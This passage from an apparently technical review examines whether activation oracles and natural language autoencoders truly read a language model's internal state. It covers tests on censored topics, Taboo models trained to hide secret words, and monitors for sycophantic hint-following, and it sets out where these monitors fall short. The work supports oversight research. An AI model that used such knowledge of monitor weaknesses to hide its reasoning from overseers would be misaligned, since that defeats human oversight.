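The oracle's best result came from steering, which works like Lindsey's concept injection. Jakkli and colleagues steered Qwen with a vector for pirates. At a low strength, Qwen's reply was nearly identical to its normal one, and a language model given the reply detected nothing unusual. But the oracle's output described Qwen as thinking about "the mysteries of the sea". At higher strengths, Qwen's replies began to sound like a pirate's.

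The sea appeared neither in the reply nor in the questions, so text inversion is an unlikely explanation. But a steering vector is easy to detect, because it pushes the activations towards one concept throughout the reply. The signal behind a particular "Wait" may be much weaker and appear only briefly. Jakkli and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on a narrow task may leave a strong, constant signal like that of a steering vector, which would explain why oracles had done well on models trained to keep secrets.

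The other positive results are weaker. The oracle chose the right reason for backtracking from four options 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model given the same words. With only 15 questions, that gap is about three answers. The oracle was also much better than the language model at predicting the words just before the reading point, with an F1 score of about 0.45 against 0.20 (1 is perfect). This confirms that the oracle reads something from activations, but in this case it is reading nearby text.

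### Censored topics with the activations removed

Researchers can ask an oracle what a censored model is hiding, which might reveal what the model knows. Jakkli and colleagues tried this with Qwen3 on the persecution of Falun Gong, the Tiananmen protests and the detention of Uyghurs. They compared the oracle with an ordinary copy of Qwen that read the transcript, and with the same oracle given no activations. The table shows how often each detected censorship.

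| Subject | Oracle with activations | Oracle without activations | Ordinary Qwen with the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falun Gong | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Tiananmen | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Uyghurs | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Nine answers per method are too few to rank the methods, but the oracle succeeded seven times without activations, so it often didn't need them. It also revealed censored information more readily without them. On Falun Gong and the Uyghurs, the ordinary Qwen described what was being censored in more detail than the oracle with activations did.

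Removing the activations is a context ablation, and it undercuts the claim that the oracle read the facts from the target. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it stores much the same facts about Tiananmen. A question such as whether the model is hiding information about organ harvesting indicates which facts are relevant. The oracle's training on unrelated questions also seems to have weakened its censorship, so it may state a fact that the target withholds. An auditor who saw only the two answers could easily conclude that the oracle got the fact from the target's activations.

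The facts are probably in the target's weights. The oracle started as a copy of Qwen, and Casademunt and colleagues elicited many such facts from Qwen3-32B without an oracle. The auditor would therefore be right that Qwen had learned about Tiananmen, even though the oracle had acted as an uncensored copy of Qwen rather than reading its activations. But the test doesn't support the stronger claim that the target was representing those facts while it gave its censored answer.

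The oracle distinguished sensitive subjects from ordinary ones every time. Jakkli and colleagues call this a low bar, and the oracle could meet it by recovering only the word "Tiananmen".

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the same work, recommends running every oracle without activations as a standard check. But oracles always receive activations in training, so running one without them may make it behave oddly, for instance by guessing more freely. Giving it activations from an unrelated text would remove the relevant information while keeping the input format the same as in training.

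### Asking about reasoning that comes later

Oracles may rely on nearby text because their training rewards it. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues therefore created new training questions in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before its answer, into two parts. Sonnet then wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the first part's words but might be answerable from its activations. The oracle received activations only from the first part.

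They tested the result on AObench, a set of 11 tasks they built for oracles, including naming Taboo words, detecting missing information and predicting backtracking. Scores are adjusted so that guessing gives 0. Replacing only the old LatentQA questions with the new ones raised the average from 0.244 to 0.310. Three more changes (more text written by the target model, activations from several layers and a stronger injection) raised it to 0.435.

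Bauer and colleagues still describe the gains in capability as marginal. The oracle's answers became more specific and contained fewer made-up details, which makes it easier to use but doesn't mean that it reads much more from the target. The conference version of the paper reports that using activations from several layers didn't substantially improve results, but the longer version attributes part of the gain to them.

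One AObench task takes identical words that follow different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ meaningfully. Bauer and colleagues report significant improvement on this task and consider it relatively clean. But the answers can differ without being correct, since an oracle that invents a new detail each time would also appear sensitive to the activations. The task therefore needs a baseline for how much answers vary when the activations are the same. A real difference could also come from the earlier words, as it may have in the edited-reasoning test.

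### Accuracy, AUC and the length of the reading window

Bauer and colleagues also argue that earlier tests underestimated oracles by scoring yes-or-no answers for accuracy. Oracles built from Qwen tend to answer "no" whatever the question. On a test of sycophancy (changing an answer to please the user), the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, which is chance, but an AUC of 0.83.

AUC is another name for AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the cases. Suppose an oracle gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and 0.20 for two sycophantic replies, and 0.10 and 0.05 for two honest ones. It answers "no" all four times, so its accuracy is 50%. But both sycophantic replies score higher than both honest ones, so its AUC is 1. The oracle's only error is that its threshold for answering "yes" is too high.

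AUC can make a tool look more practical than it is. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* points out that calculating AUC within each conversation effectively allows a different cut-off for each one, while a deployed monitor uses one cut-off for all of them.

The objection also doesn't explain the earlier sycophancy result, because Jakkli and colleagues had already used AUC there and got only 0.55 to 0.60. Their test had 10 prompts with a hint about the user's preference and 10 without. If each prompt produced one reply, an AUC near chance would have a standard error of about 0.13, so some of the gap between the two studies could be noise. A probe on the same activations reached 0.77, but the researchers tested it on its training data. It may also have learned to recognise which answer the reasoning supported, since Qwen consistently gave one answer with the hint and the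 other without it.

The second objection is that a single activation gives the oracle too little information. When Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack, the original oracle's explanations averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it was given only the last activation, and 2.10 when it was given the last 50. With about 20 activations, the oracle matched an ordinary Qwen3-8B that had the full text, and with 50 it did better.

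Li and colleagues found that more activations also make text inversion easier, so we would expect the oracle to score higher with 50 activations if it were rebuilding the text. The oracle did beat an ordinary Qwen that had the text, but that model had not been trained to answer such questions.

### Are hard-to-guess questions enough?

Asking about reasoning that the target hasn't written yet reduces the problem of text inversion but doesn't remove it. Sonnet judged which questions would be hard to answer from the visible part, but the oracle may find them easier. The oracle is a copy of the target, so if it can recover the first part of the reasoning, it may continue that reasoning much as the target did, and could then answer correctly without reading any plan from the activations.

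The best control would be a copy of the same model that trains on the same questions but receives the earlier text instead of activations. Bauer and colleagues ran this baseline once, early in their project, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They mention it only in a footnote because they weren't confident in the result. If that result held across all the tasks, oracles would offer no advantage for monitoring a model whose text is available. They could still be useful for finding out what a particular activation contains, or for examining a model whose weights differ from the oracle's.

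### Replaying the same conversation

Later work found at most a small advantage from a model's original activations. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, asked models to judge whether someone in an anecdote was in the wrong, and included a hint about the answer the user preferred. A monitor, which was a small trained addition to the target model, had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. It could use all of the model's activations on the conversation.

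They trained separate monitors on the original conversation and on three altered versions. Two versions kept every word but changed the activations. One packed the conversation into a single message, and the other added a system prompt (general instructions before the conversation) that described the conversation as a replay. The third version paraphrased the user's text. Every monitor had to predict what happened in the original run. The table gives their AUROC.

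| What the monitor read | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversation | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Same words in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same words after a system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

The original activations improved on the best altered version by at most 0.014. Changing the words lowered performance far more than changing the activations on the same words. In a separate test, Oldfield and colleagues added or subtracted a random vector at the target's answer. Monitors could learn to tell which they had done, although nothing in the text indicated it, so an inability to read activations doesn't explain the small gain from the original ones.

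Original activations helped more when paraphrasing the anecdote changed the model's answer without the hint. These cases are presumably close decisions, where small differences in the model's state matter most.

The comparison shows that when the same model rereads the same words, it can reconstruct most of what the monitor needs. It doesn't show that an outside reader would do as well, because even the monitors on altered versions used the target's own weights and could draw on whatever made that model likely to follow a hint.

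In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an outside reader, Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the target's behaviour. For instance, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers changed the names "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Giving Opus an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder didn't improve its predictions. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

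Part of the reason may be that the transcript already contained most of the useful evidence. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* argues in general that adding activations to the transcript can improve a monitor only on claims that the transcript doesn't settle. This assumes an ideal reader. A weaker one can miss what the text implies, as Qwen did with bloggers' ages in Bazzani and Mossing's test.

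### The same text in models with different secrets

When a model has learned a secret word in training, the transcript doesn't determine what the word is. Torrielli and colleagues made Taboo models that hid "moon", "ship" or "snow", one for each word from each of four base models. They gave these models identical prompts, which asked for the secret without containing any of the three words, and read the activations with natural language autoencoders trained on the original base models.

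The descriptions named the model's own word at 12 to 25% of the positions in the shared text, and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. This difference must come from what fine-tuning changed in the targets' weights, because all three models read the same text and the same verbalizer described them. That rules out the verbalizer's own knowledge and text inversion, whether of nearby words or the whole prompt. Bersia and Gaintseva reached the same conclusion for activation oracles with their same-text prompts, though only for models that readily gave hints.

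An auditor who doesn't know the secret still has to decide which descriptions to trust, since the descriptions from most positions don't name it. Repeating the question can help. In a Taboo test by Bauer and colleagues, an oracle's answers were right 46.6% of the time. In the 19.4% of cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right. Checking for agreement wouldn't catch an error that the oracle makes every time.

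As with the first Taboo models, these implanted words may also be easier to read than facts from ordinary training.
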